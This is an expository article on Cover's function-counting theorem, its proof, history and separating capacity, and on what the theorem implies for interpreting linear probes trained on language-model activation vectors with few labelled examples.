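# Cover's function-counting theorem and the capacity of linear probes

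## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for its examples to be separable?

Cover's function-counting theorem, a result in combinatorial geometry, gives the exact number of ways a hyperplane can split N points into two classes. A hyperplane is a flat boundary, such as a line in the plane, a plane in three-dimensional space, or the equivalent in higher dimensions. Cover proved the theorem in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a report for the US Air Force, though later authors usually cite his 1965 journal article. He was studying linear threshold units, which were pattern-recognition hardware of the time. A linear threshold unit multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the products and outputs one of two answers according to the sign of the total.

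The same device, now called a linear probe, is a standard tool for studying the inside of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability (the effort to explain a network from its internal workings), lists probes among the tools that researchers use most. A researcher trains a probe to predict some property of a text, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers that the network computes while processing it. A good score is then taken as evidence that the network represents the property. Cover's count affects how strong that evidence is, because networks compute thousands of numbers per input and researchers often have only a few hundred labelled examples. With so many more numbers than examples, a hyperplane can almost always reproduce any labelling of the examples, even a meaningless one.

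### Activation vectors and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. The length of this list, m, is the model's width, and the numbers are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space.

A model produces a vector for every token of a sentence at every layer, so building a probe requires choosing a token and a layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the vector at the final token, as is usual for truth probes. In these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final position can draw on the whole sentence. The layer must still be chosen, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that the accuracy of truth probes peaked in the middle layers of every model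 tested.

The probe itself is a single formula:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of m weights, w · x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a number called the bias. An output of +1 means "true" and −1 means "false". The points where w · x + b = 0 form a hyperplane; w is perpendicular to it, and b shifts it away from the origin. The name "linear probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which attached classifiers like this to each layer of a network without affecting the network's own training. Training a probe changes only w and b.

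Training means choosing w and b from labelled examples. Logistic regression, a common method, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right)$$

where y_i is +1 or −1. A term is close to zero when its point lies far out on the correct side and grows steadily as the point moves over to the wrong side. The sum is convex, meaning that it has no local minima in which an optimiser could get stuck. So if any hyperplane splits the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights will find one. Multiplying w and b by a large constant brings the sum as near to zero as one likes, and once the sum is below log 2 no single term can belong to a misclassified point.

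Researchers also use linear support vector machines and mass-mean probes. A linear support vector machine picks the hyperplane with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. A mass-mean probe sets w to the difference between the average "true" vector and the average "false" one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tried both alongside logistic regression. Because a mass-mean probe depends only on the two averages, it can misclassify training points even when a perfect split exists.

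The rest of the subject depends on the difference between a probe's training accuracy and its held-out accuracy. Training accuracy is the share of the training examples that fall on the correct side of the hyperplane. Held-out accuracy is the same share computed on examples that weren't used to fit or choose the probe. *How Context Shapes Truth* used a typical split, training on 80% of the statements and testing on the other 20%. If a researcher trains one probe per layer, tests them all on the same 20% and reports the best, those examples have been used to choose the probe and no longer count as held out. Choosing the probe with a third set of examples, for validation, avoids this. Some papers report AUROC instead of accuracy, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value of w · x + b than a randomly chosen false one.

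### Which labelings can a hyperplane produce?

The meaning of the labels does not affect the geometry. A dichotomy assigns each of N points to class + or class −, so there are 2^N dichotomies. Cover counts a dichotomy separately from the one that swaps its two classes.

A dichotomy is linearly separable if some w and b exist such that

$$w \cdot x + b > 0 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in class } +, \qquad w \cdot x + b < 0 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in class } -.$$

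*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives the same definition with a threshold t in place of −b. The inequalities are strict, so a hyperplane that passes through one of the points does not separate them. A probe can reach 100% training accuracy if and only if the dichotomy defined by the labels is separable.

Two finite classes are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet, so we can check separability without searching for w. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. For two points it is the segment between them, and for three points not on a line it is the filled triangle.

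One direction of the proof is short. If a hyperplane separates the classes, w · x + b is positive at every + point and therefore at every weighted average of + points; by the same reasoning it is negative throughout the hull of the − points, and no point can be in both. For the converse, suppose that the hulls do not meet. Then there is a closest pair, p in the + hull and q in the − hull, some positive distance apart. Put the hyperplane through the midpoint between them, at right angles to the line joining them. No point r of the + hull can lie nearer to this hyperplane than p does, because then a small step from p towards r would stay inside the hull and end up closer to q, contradicting the choice of p and q. The same argument covers the − side. (This is also the hyperplane that a support vector machine finds, and its margin is half the distance from p to q.)

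All eight dichotomies of the points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in the plane are separable. Two of them place all three points in one class, so the other class's hull is empty and any line with all three points on one side works. The other six place one point in one class and two in the other, and a corner of a triangle never lies on the opposite side. If the points are instead (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), the middle point lies on the segment between the other two, so no line can separate it from them.

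Any four points in the plane have at least one dichotomy that no line can separate. For example, the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), have sixteen dichotomies. Two put all the corners in one class, eight put one corner in one class and three in the other, and four put two adjacent corners in each class. In these fourteen, the hulls are disjoint. The remaining two put one diagonal pair in each class, and their hulls intersect because the diagonals cross at (½, ½). We can also show algebraically that these two are not separable. For any w and b, the values of w · x + b at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the values at (1,0) and (0,1), so one pair cannot both be positive while the other pair are both negative.

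Moving the points does not make more dichotomies separable. If the fourth point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, say at (1,1) with the others at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), the diagonals no longer cross, but no line can separate the inner point from the outer three because it lies in their convex hull. This again rules out two dichotomies and leaves fourteen. Cover's theorem extends this agreement to any number of points in any dimension.

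### The bias as an extra dimension

Cover's theorem is simplest for hyperplanes that pass through the origin, those with b = 0, which he calls homogeneous. Probes normally have a bias. A small change of notation reconciles the two. Put a 1 in front of every activation vector and put the bias in front of the weights:

$$\tilde{x} = (1, x), \qquad \tilde{w} = (b, w), \qquad \tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{x} = w \cdot x + b.$$

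A hyperplane with a bias in m dimensions thus does the same work as a hyperplane through the origin in m + 1 dimensions.

For example, let m = 1 and suppose the task is to separate the number 3 from 1 and 2. A homogeneous rule on the line can only separate positive numbers from negative ones, so it fails. With a bias of −2.5, the rule sign(x − 2.5) succeeds. In the enlarged space, the numbers become the points (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3), and the rule's boundary becomes a line through the origin with slope 2.5, which passes between (1,2) and (1,3).

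Here d is the number of free weights in the probe, including the bias, so d = m + 1. Papers often write d for the width m alone, which makes little difference when the width is several thousand. The difference matters in the plane, where m = 2 and d = 3. A line with a bias can produce all eight dichotomies of three points that are not all on one line. A line through the origin can produce only six, provided no two of the points are in line with the origin. As the line makes one full turn, it passes over each point twice, and the labelling changes only at those six moments.

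The three points in a row caused a problem because their enlarged vectors, (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,2,0), are linearly dependent, since the first plus the third equals twice the second. Cover's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the points are in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer of the enlarged vectors is linearly independent.

Cover also allowed patterns that are not vectors. He assumed only a fixed list of measurements φ that turns each pattern into d numbers, and he counted the dichotomies of the patterns that a hyperplane in the space of measurements can produce. For a probe on a language model, the patterns are texts, and φ(text) is a 1 followed by the activation vector.

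### From a separating hyperplane to a claim about the network

The inference examined here is that if a linear probe separates a concept's examples from the rest, the network encodes the concept linearly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* works with the hypothesis that a hyperplane divides the representations of true and false statements, and takes the direction perpendicular to it to be a "truth direction". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that, after some pre-processing, identified true and false statements in a test set with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. It concludes that the model is already determining truth in its early to middle layers. Accuracy on a test set is much better evidence than a perfect training score, but we are still making an inference when we go from a classifier recovering truth from this layer to the model determining truth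 there.

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested separability directly in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They collected activation vectors from 11 open models for abstracts of scientific papers in six fields, then fitted a support vector machine with a very large penalty on errors to each of the 15 pairs of fields. They called a pair separable if the machine made no errors. All 15 pairs were separable in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but none were separable at any layer of GPT-2. They concluded that language models "organize semantic knowledge along interpretable linear dimensions".

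They dropped economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because sets smaller than the width of the model become "trivially linearly separable". Their smallest remaining pair has 31,324 abstracts, about six times the width of their widest model, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the result. Most probing studies use far fewer examples.

Researchers also infer from a failure to separate examples that a linear representation is absent. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) plotted activation vectors for prompts with positive and negative emotions along the two directions of greatest variance. In the smaller models the two clouds overlapped, which the paper took to suggest a lack of linear representations. By the hull test, the plot alone is weak evidence, because hulls that meet in the full space must also meet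 in a two-dimensional projection, but hulls that are disjoint in the full space can easily overlap there too. The paper's comparison of probe test accuracy across models of different widths is better evidence, although a wider model also gives its probe more weights.

Linear separability and linear encoding are different claims. A finite set of labeled points is linearly separable if some hyperplane divides them according to their labels. Linear encoding means that the network represents the concept as a direction in activation space, which should hold for inputs outside any such set. Separability also doesn't determine a single direction. Because there are finitely many points and none lies on the hyperplane, the hyperplane can tilt slightly without any point changing sides, so the perpendicular direction a researcher finds depends on the training method as well as the network. *Understanding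 AI from the Inside* notes that high probe accuracy means one can decode the property from the activations, which is a correlational finding and weaker than a causal one about the model's computation.

### Four hundred statements

We will use one example throughout. A researcher writes 500 short factual statements, half of them true, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and half false, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy". She feeds each one to a model of width 4,096 and records the activation vector at the final token in one middle layer. She sets 100 statements aside and trains a linear probe on the other 400, so N = 400 and d = 4,097. The load is N/d, the number of training examples per free weight. Here it is about 0.098, so the probe has roughly ten weights for every training statement.

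These proportions are ordinary. The table shows widths that Saglam and colleagues list for the models they studied, and the load that 400 training examples would produce at each width.

| Model | Parameters | Width m | Free weights d | Load at N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 768 | 769 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,600 | 1,601 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 3,072 | 3,073 | 0.13 |
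| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 3,584 | 3,585 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | 4,097 | 0.098 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 billion | 5,120 | 5,121 | 0.078 |

A model's width grows much more slowly than its parameter count. Mistral Small 3 has nearly 200 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 but is less than seven times as wide. Even so, with 400 examples, a probe on any model in the table has more weights than examples.

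The 400 statements have 2^400 dichotomies, or about 2.6 × 10^120. One sorts the statements by truth, another sorts them by whether they contain an odd number of letters, and nearly all the rest follow no rule that anyone could describe. In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) asks the general question: of all the ways to partition a set of points into two classes, how many can a hyperplane achieve?

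## How many labelings of N points can a hyperplane produce?

The answer depends on two numbers, N and d. If the points are in general position, the number of dichotomies that a hyperplane through the origin can produce is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1, and is zero when k is larger than N − 1. Since a bias amounts to one extra dimension, the formula also covers ordinary probes, with d = m + 1. For four points in the plane and a line with a bias, d = 3 and C(4,3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which agrees with the counts for the square and for the triangle with a point inside it.

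As long as the points stay in general position, moving them can change which dichotomies are separable but not how many. Harding, in *The Number of Partitions of a Set of N Points*, drew four points in two different arrangements and counted seven splits in each. (He treated a split and its swap as the same, so his counts are half of Cover's.) Two of the seven splits divide the points two against two when the points form a square, and three do when one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others.

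### General position

General position requires that no vector be a weighted sum of d − 1 or fewer of the others. For a hyperplane with a bias, this means that no three points in the plane lie on one line, and no four points in three-dimensional space lie on one plane.

Random points from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability one. If the vectors are drawn one at a time, a new vector can break the condition only by landing in the span of d − 1 or fewer earlier ones. There are finitely many such spans, and each lies in a hyperplane, which has zero volume, so the probability of landing in any of them is zero. This still holds when the first coordinate of every vector is fixed at 1 to allow for the bias, because the points that would break the condition still lie in finitely many hyperplanes in activation space.

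Cover showed that for points drawn independently from one distribution, the exact requirement is that every hyperplane has probability zero. The coordinates can be correlated and the points can form tight clusters as long as this holds. For example, *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to the rows of a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers.

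This argument does not strictly apply to activation vectors, because they are computed from texts, which do not come from a continuous distribution. But when N is at most d, general position requires only that the N vectors be linearly independent, which a researcher can check by computing the rank of the matrix with one row per example. If the points are not in general position, there are fewer than C(N,d) separable dichotomies, as Häberle and Bölcskei note, so the formula still gives an upper bound.

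### The proof: adding one point

Cover's 1964 report proves the theorem by working out how the count changes when a point is added. The proof uses a lemma about adding a new point y to a separable dichotomy of N points. The dichotomy stays separable whichever class y is added to if and only if some hyperplane through the origin separates the original N points and passes through y.

Suppose first that y can join either class. Then some weight vector w₁ separates the old points correctly with w₁ · y > 0, and some w₂ separates them correctly with w₂ · y < 0. Combine the two:

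$$w^* = |w_2 \cdot y|\, w_1 + (w_1 \cdot y)\, w_2$$

Both coefficients are positive, and w₁ and w₂ have dot products of the same sign with each old point, so the dot product with w* has that sign too and w* still separates the old points. At y the two terms cancel, so w* · y = 0 and the hyperplane passes through y. Cover reached the same conclusion by noting that the separating weight vectors form a connected set, so w · y cannot change from positive to negative within it without passing through zero.

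Now suppose that w* separates the old points and w* · y = 0. For ε > 0, the vector w* + εy has the value ε|y|² at y, which is positive, so it puts y in class +. The values of w* at the old points are nonzero, so none of them changes sign if ε is small enough. Similarly, w* − εy puts y in class − and keeps the old labels.

The lemma gives a recurrence for C(N,d). Removing the new point y from a separable dichotomy of N + 1 points leaves a separable dichotomy of the other N. Conversely, each of the C(N,d) separable dichotomies of those N points extends to y in one or two ways. So C(N+1,d) equals C(N,d) plus the number that extend in two ways, and by the lemma these are the ones that a hyperplane through y can produce.

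A hyperplane through the origin with weight vector w passes through y exactly when w · y = 0. These weight vectors form the (d − 1)-dimensional subspace perpendicular to y. For any w in this subspace, projecting x onto the subspace doesn't change w · x. The number of dichotomies of the N points that these hyperplanes can produce is therefore the number of separable dichotomies of the projected points in d − 1 dimensions.

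The projected points are also in general position. If d − 1 of them were linearly dependent, some weighted sum of the corresponding original points would be a multiple of y. Those d − 1 points together with y would then be d dependent vectors, which general position rules out. So the number of dichotomies that extend in two ways is C(N,d−1), and

$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

The recurrence needs starting values. A single nonzero point can go on either side of a hyperplane, so C(1,d) = 2 whenever d is at least 1. In zero dimensions the only weight vector is zero, and it puts no point strictly on either side, so C(1,0) = 0. Cover also sets the count to zero for negative d.

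Orhan writes out the first few rounds of substituting the recurrence into itself, and the coefficients that appear are 1, 1, then 1, 2, 1, then 1, 3, 3, 1, the rows of Pascal's triangle. Each use of the recurrence removes one point and splits the count into two terms, one that keeps the dimension and one that lowers it by one. After N − 1 rounds, every term has one point. The dimension has been lowered exactly k times in binom(N−1,k) of these terms, and each of those equals C(1,d−k), which is 2 when k is at most d − 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding up the terms gives C(N,d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1,k).

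### The recurrence on four points

The square illustrates each step of the proof. We start with the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), which have C(3,3) = 8 separable dichotomies, and add (1,1).

A line through (1,1) can leave the other three corners on one side, separate (1,0) from the other two, or separate (0,1) from the other two. Either side can be labeled positive, so these lines produce six dichotomies of the three corners, matching C(3,2) = 6. Shifting the line slightly can put (1,1) in either class, so these six give twelve dichotomies of the full square.

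The other two dichotomies of the old corners put (0,0) alone in one class. No line through (1,1) can separate (0,0) from the other two corners, because (0,0) lies between them as seen from (1,1). The new corner must therefore be in the same class as (1,0) and (0,1), so each of these two dichotomies extends in only one way. The total is 12 + 2 = 14.

The two missing labelings give (0,0) and (1,1) one label and the other two corners the opposite label. If 0 means false and 1 means true, one of these labelings is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one input is true, and the other is its negation. No linear threshold unit with two inputs can compute either one.

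On a line, where m = 1 and d = 2, the dichotomies can be counted directly. Reed and Marks (1999) observe in their neural networks textbook, *Neural Smithing*, that the boundary can fall in any of the N − 1 gaps between neighbouring points, with either side as class +, and that two more dichotomies put all the points in one class. The total is 2(N − 1) + 2 = 2N, which matches the formula's 2(1 + N − 1).

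### How the count compares with 2^N

The table gives C(N,d) for small N and d. By the recurrence, each entry is the sum of the entry directly above it and the one above and to the left, provided the two rows are for consecutive values of N.

| N | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | All dichotomies, 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
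| 5 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 62 | 64 |
| 7 | 14 | 44 | 84 | 114 | 128 |
| 8 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 198 | 256 |
| 10 | 20 | 92 | 260 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 382 | 2,320 | 10,072 | 1,048,576 |

Harding's count for five points in the plane was 11 splits, which is half of the 22 in the table.

When N is at most d, the entry equals 2^N, so every dichotomy is separable. The sum in the formula then includes every term in row N−1 of Pascal's triangle. Those terms add up to 2^(N−1), and doubling gives 2^N.

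Linear algebra gives the same result without the theorem. If the N vectors are linearly independent, the equations

$$w \cdot x_i = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

have a solution for any numbers y_i whatever, including any pattern of +1 and −1. So the probe trained on 400 statements with 4,097 weights can produce all 2^400 labelings, provided that the 400 enlarged vectors are linearly independent. It can even make its total, w · x + b, come out at exactly +1 or −1 on every statement.

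With one point more than there are weights, N = d + 1, the formula gives 2^N − 2. Exactly two dichotomies fail, however large d is, and we can say which. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers a_i, not all zero, with

$$a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + \dots + a_{d+1} x_{d+1} = 0.$$

General position means that none of the a_i can be zero. Since the sum of the a_i x_i is zero, the sum of the a_i (w · x_i) is also zero for any w. If every w · x_i had the same sign as its a_i, this second sum would be positive, and if every one had the opposite sign, it would be negative. So the pattern of signs of the a_i is not separable, and neither is its opposite. For the corners of the unit square, (0,0) + (1,1) − (1,0) − (0,1) = 0, and the bias coordinates also cancel, so the two inseparable labelings are XOR and its negation. A point inside a triangle is a weighted average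 of the corners, so its coefficient has the opposite sign to theirs, and the two inseparable labelings give it one label and all three corners the other.

The probe with 4,097 weights could therefore fit all but two of the 2^4098 labelings of 4,098 statements in general position.

Further down each column, the count falls far behind 2^N. It is exactly half of 2^N at N = 2d, and beyond that it grows only as a polynomial in N of degree d − 1, while 2^N doubles with each added point. At N = 20 and d = 5, fewer than 1% of the dichotomies are separable.

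### The same count in weight space

The theorem has a dual form in which points and weights swap roles. A weight vector w is a point in a d-dimensional space, called weight space. A training example x defines a hyperplane in that space, the set of all w with w · x = 0. This hyperplane separates the weights that put x in class + from those that put it in class −.

Each of the N examples defines a hyperplane through the origin of weight space, and these hyperplanes cut the space into regions. Two weight vectors label every example alike exactly when they lie in the same region, so the number of regions is the number of separable dichotomies, C(N,d). Baldi and Vershynin (2018), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions, Hyperplane Arrangements, and Random Tensors*, illustrate this with three points in the plane, which give three lines through the origin and six regions.

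A new hyperplane splits each region it passes through in two and leaves the others whole. The N old hyperplanes intersect the new one in subspaces one dimension lower, which divide it into C(N,d−1) pieces. Each piece lies inside a different old region, so the new hyperplane adds C(N,d−1) regions. This gives the recurrence C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d−1).

For four points in the plane with a bias, weight space has three dimensions. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any label, so only its direction matters, and the directions form a sphere. Each example cuts the sphere along a great circle. Cut the Knot's *Hemisphere Coverage* gives n² − n + 2 as the number of regions that n great circles create, which is 14 for n = 4.

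Each side of one of these regions corresponds to an example that could switch class while the others keep theirs. For the corners of the square, six of the regions have four sides and eight are triangles. The triangles correspond to the dichotomies with one corner alone in its class, where the opposite corner can't switch because the result would be XOR or its negation.

In d dimensions each region is a cone, and every weight vector in the cone reaches 100% training accuracy on the same labels. Cover and Efron (1967) studied the size and shape of these cones in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*. The cones together fill weight space, so each occupies on average 1/C(N,d) of all directions. For 400 statements and 4,097 weights, this is 2^−400, or about 4 × 10^−121. A probe with random weights has practically no chance of matching a given labeling, even though each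 labeling has a probe that matches it.

Their count of the faces of the cones gives the average number of examples that border a region:

$$\frac{2N\, C(N-1,d-1)}{C(N,d)}$$

With N = 4 and d = 3 this is 48/14, or about 3.4, which matches the average number of sides when the sphere is divided into six four-sided regions and eight triangles. As N grows with d fixed, the average approaches 2(d − 1). For points in the plane with a bias, the limit is 4, so even with thousands of points, only about four determine the boundary of an average region, and removing the others would not enlarge it.

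Cover's report also states the theorem in terms of subspaces. As w varies, the list of outputs (w · x₁, …, w · x_N) traces out a d-dimensional subspace of N-dimensional space. The signs of the outputs give the labels, so each labeling corresponds to an orthant, the equivalent of a quadrant in any number of dimensions. By the theorem, a d-dimensional subspace in general position meets C(N,d) of the 2^N orthants. For example, the plane u + v + s = 0 in three-dimensional space meets six of the eight octants. It misses the two where the coordinates are all positive or all negative, because such coordinates can't add up to zero.

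### From Steiner to Cover

Geometers knew the count more than a century before anyone used it for pattern recognition. Cover and Efron trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who generalised it to d dimensions. Schläfli's treatise on higher-dimensional geometry dates from 1852. *Random conical tessellations*, a paper on cones like those of Cover and Efron, calls them "Schläfli cones" after him.

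In 1962 J. G. Wendel used the count to find the probability that N random points on a sphere all lie in one hemisphere. *From bocce to positivity* (2014) gives a readable version of his solution, which relies on Schläfli's. Suppose each point is as likely to fall at x as at −x. Fix the lines through the origin on which the points fall, and let a fair coin flip for each point decide which end of its line it takes. The points lie in one hemisphere if some w has a positive inner product with all of them. This happens for exactly C(N,d) of the 2^N outcomes, so the probability is C(N,d)/2^N.

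Wendel heard the problem from the statistician L. J. Savage, who had solved it for four points on an ordinary sphere and got 7/8. This equals 14/16, the fraction of the dichotomies of four points that a line can produce.

Harding came to the theorem from cluster analysis, which sorts individuals into groups by their characteristics. He wanted to know how many two-group splits of a data set he would have to examine if the groups' convex hulls could not overlap. He proved the same recurrence independently, and a referee told him about Schläfli. He noted that neither the formula nor his proof suggested a way to list the separable splits without going through all the others.

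Engineers in threshold logic, the design of circuits from linear threshold units, also needed the count to find out how many logical functions a single unit could compute. In his report, Cover credits R. O. Winder, S. H. Cameron, R. D. Joseph and the trio of Perkins, Willis and Whitmore with applying the theorem to separable partitions, and says they all used variants of Schläfli's proof. Cameron's paper, on how complex a network must be to compute any logical function, is from a bionics symposium in December 1960.

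A logical function of n inputs assigns true or false to each of the 2^n corners of an n-dimensional cube. A threshold unit with a bias has n + 1 weights, so it can compute at most C(2^n, n+1) of these functions. For two inputs the limit is 14, which is the exact number. For three inputs the limit is 128, but the exact number is 104 because the points are not in general position, as the four corners of each face lie in one plane. Baldi and Vershynin report that the counting argument gives an upper limit of 2^(n²), and that Yu. Zuev showed in 1989 that n² is the correct leading term in the exponent. With ten inputs, a threshold unit can compute at most 2^100 of the 2^1024 logical functions.

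Cover began this work with Bradley Efron, and in the report of February 1964 he mentioned that they were preparing a joint paper, which appeared in 1967. His own contributions in 1964 included the proof by the lemma, which deals directly with dichotomies instead of regions. He also proposed 2d as the natural capacity of a threshold unit and extended the theorem from hyperplanes to curved surfaces. The result carries his name because of his 1965 article in a journal for computer engineers.

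### Curved boundaries

The extension works because the proof never uses the coordinates of the patterns themselves. Take Cover's d fixed measurements φ₁, …, φ_d of each pattern x, and consider all the surfaces of the form

$$w_1 \varphi_1(x) + w_2 \varphi_2(x) + \dots + w_d \varphi_d(x) = 0.$$

The surface may be curved in the space of patterns, but its equation is linear in the weights, so it is a hyperplane through the origin in the space of measurements. If the measurement vectors are in general position, which here means that no d patterns lie on one surface of the family, the number of separable dichotomies is C(N,d). *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) states the theorem in this general form, where the count depends only on the number of points and the number of measurements.

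Circles in the plane are a good example. The usual equation of a circle, |x − c|² = r², is not linear in the centre c and the radius r. Multiplied out, it has the form

$$w_1 + w_2 x_1 + w_3 x_2 + w_4 (x_1^2 + x_2^2) = 0,$$

which is linear in four weights. (When w₄ = 0 the circle becomes a straight line, so lines belong to the family.) Since C(4,4) = 16, circles can produce every dichotomy of four points, provided that the four don't all lie on one circle or line. For (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (2,2), the circle of radius 1 around (0.8, 0.8) contains (1,0) and (0,1) and leaves out the other two.

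The corners of a square lie on one circle, so circles still fail on XOR, but ellipses succeed. Baldi and Vershynin count seven ways to divide the corners with lines and eight with ellipses. Each division gives two functions, so lines produce 14 functions and ellipses produce 16. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a single extra measurement is also enough, because the corners are in general position with respect to (1, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ is positive at (1,0) and (0,1) and negative at (0,0) and (1,1).

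For polynomial surfaces of degree r in m dimensions, Cover counted the coefficients, of which there are

$$d = \binom{m+r}{r}.$$

With r = 1 this is m + 1, the number of weights of a hyperplane with a bias. With r = 2 it is the number of weights of a general quadric, a family that includes ellipses and their higher-dimensional relatives. A quadric in the plane has 6 weights. For activation vectors of width 4,096, a quadric has 8,394,753 weights, so a quadratic probe could fit any labeling of that many points in general position. A sphere in the same space has only 4,098 weights, one more than a hyperplane, so spherical and flat boundaries can fit almost the same number of labelings.

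Cover also counted the labelings when the surface must pass through certain fixed points. Each fixed point removes one free weight, so if there are k of them, in general position with the rest, the count falls to C(N,d−k). For example, lines through a given point of the plane can split N other points in C(N,2) = 2N ways, the same number as for N points on a line.

These results require the measurements to stay fixed while the weights vary. This holds for a linear probe because the language model doesn't change. Training a probe with a hidden layer adjusts the measurements along with the final weights, so setting d to the probe's total number of weights in C(N,d) doesn't give the number of labelings it can produce.

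## Why does the threshold fall at two samples per dimension?

Dividing Cover's count by the total number of dichotomies turns it into a probability. Suppose that the N points are in general position and that a fair coin decides the class of each one. All 2^N dichotomies are then equally likely, and the chance of getting a linearly separable one is

$$P(N,d) = \frac{C(N,d)}{2^N} = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

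Each term of this sum, divided by 2^(N−1), is the probability of getting exactly k heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. So P(N,d) is the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads:

$$P(N,d) = \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(N-1, \tfrac12) \le d-1\right].$$

When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses. This number is odd, so exactly one of heads or tails comes up at most d − 1 times. The coin is fair, so each is equally likely to be the minority, and P(2d,d), the probability of at most d − 1 heads, is exactly 1/2 for every d. Each labeled example requires y_i (w · x_i) > 0, so Cover also stated the result in terms of inequalities, where a set of 2d random inequalities in d unknowns has a solution with probability 1/2.

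Only the labels need to be random. The points can be anywhere, provided that they are in general position.

### Each point uses up half a dimension

The symmetry argument shows that the halfway point is 2d but doesn't give much sense of why. The recurrence from the proof of the theorem is more helpful. Dividing C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d−1) by 2^(N+1) gives

$$P(N+1,d) = \tfrac12 P(N,d) + \tfrac12 P(N,d-1).$$

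Adding a point with a random label therefore changes the probability of separation in the same way as tossing a coin and taking away one dimension if it lands heads. The probe starts with d dimensions and loses half a dimension per point on average, so it runs out after about 2d points. (No particular point removes a dimension. The statement is about the average over all labelings.)

Cover made this precise by adding the points one at a time, each with a random label, and asking how many he could add before separation failed. The probability that the first N points are separable equals the probability that N − 1 fair coin tosses produce fewer than d heads, which means that the d-th head comes on toss N or later. So the largest separable N has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads.

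The wait for a single head has mean 2 and variance 2. The wait for d heads is the sum of d independent waits, so its mean and variance are both 2d. Cover gave 2d as both the mean and the median, which confirmed a conjecture by J. Koford and agreed with experiments by Koford and R. Brown. He therefore took 2d patterns, or two per adjustable weight, as the separating capacity of a threshold unit.

### How sharp is the threshold?

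With d = 4,096, the mean is 8,192 points and the standard deviation is √8192, or about 90, which is about 1% of the mean. In points per dimension, the standard deviation is √(2/d), which is 0.45 for d = 10, 0.14 for d = 100 and 0.02 for d = 4,096.

The table gives P(N,d) at five loads, with N rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Load N/d | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
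| 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.999998 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.031 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻³⁰⁴ |

For d = 10, raising the load from 1.9 to 2.1 adds two points, from 19 to 21, and the probability of separation falls only modestly. For d = 4,096, the same change in load adds about 820 points, or about nine standard deviations, and separation goes from almost certain to almost impossible.

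Across the whole curve, P(N,d) is approximately Φ(z), where z = (2d − N)/√N and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Cover stated this as a limit, and Orhan derived the same formula by approximating the binomial coefficients. For d = 100 and N = 190, z is 0.73 and Φ(z) is 0.77, which matches the table. At a fixed load β, z equals (2 − β)√(d/β). If β is below 2, z grows without limit as d increases, so the probability tends to 1. If β is above 2, z decreases without limit and the probability tends to 0.

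### Separating capacity and VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is another common measure of what a classifier can fit. It is the largest number of points that the classifier can label in every possible way, for at least one arrangement of the points. Hyperplanes with d free weights have VC dimension d, because they can separate every labeling of d points in general position, but any d + 1 points have at least one labeling that they cannot separate.

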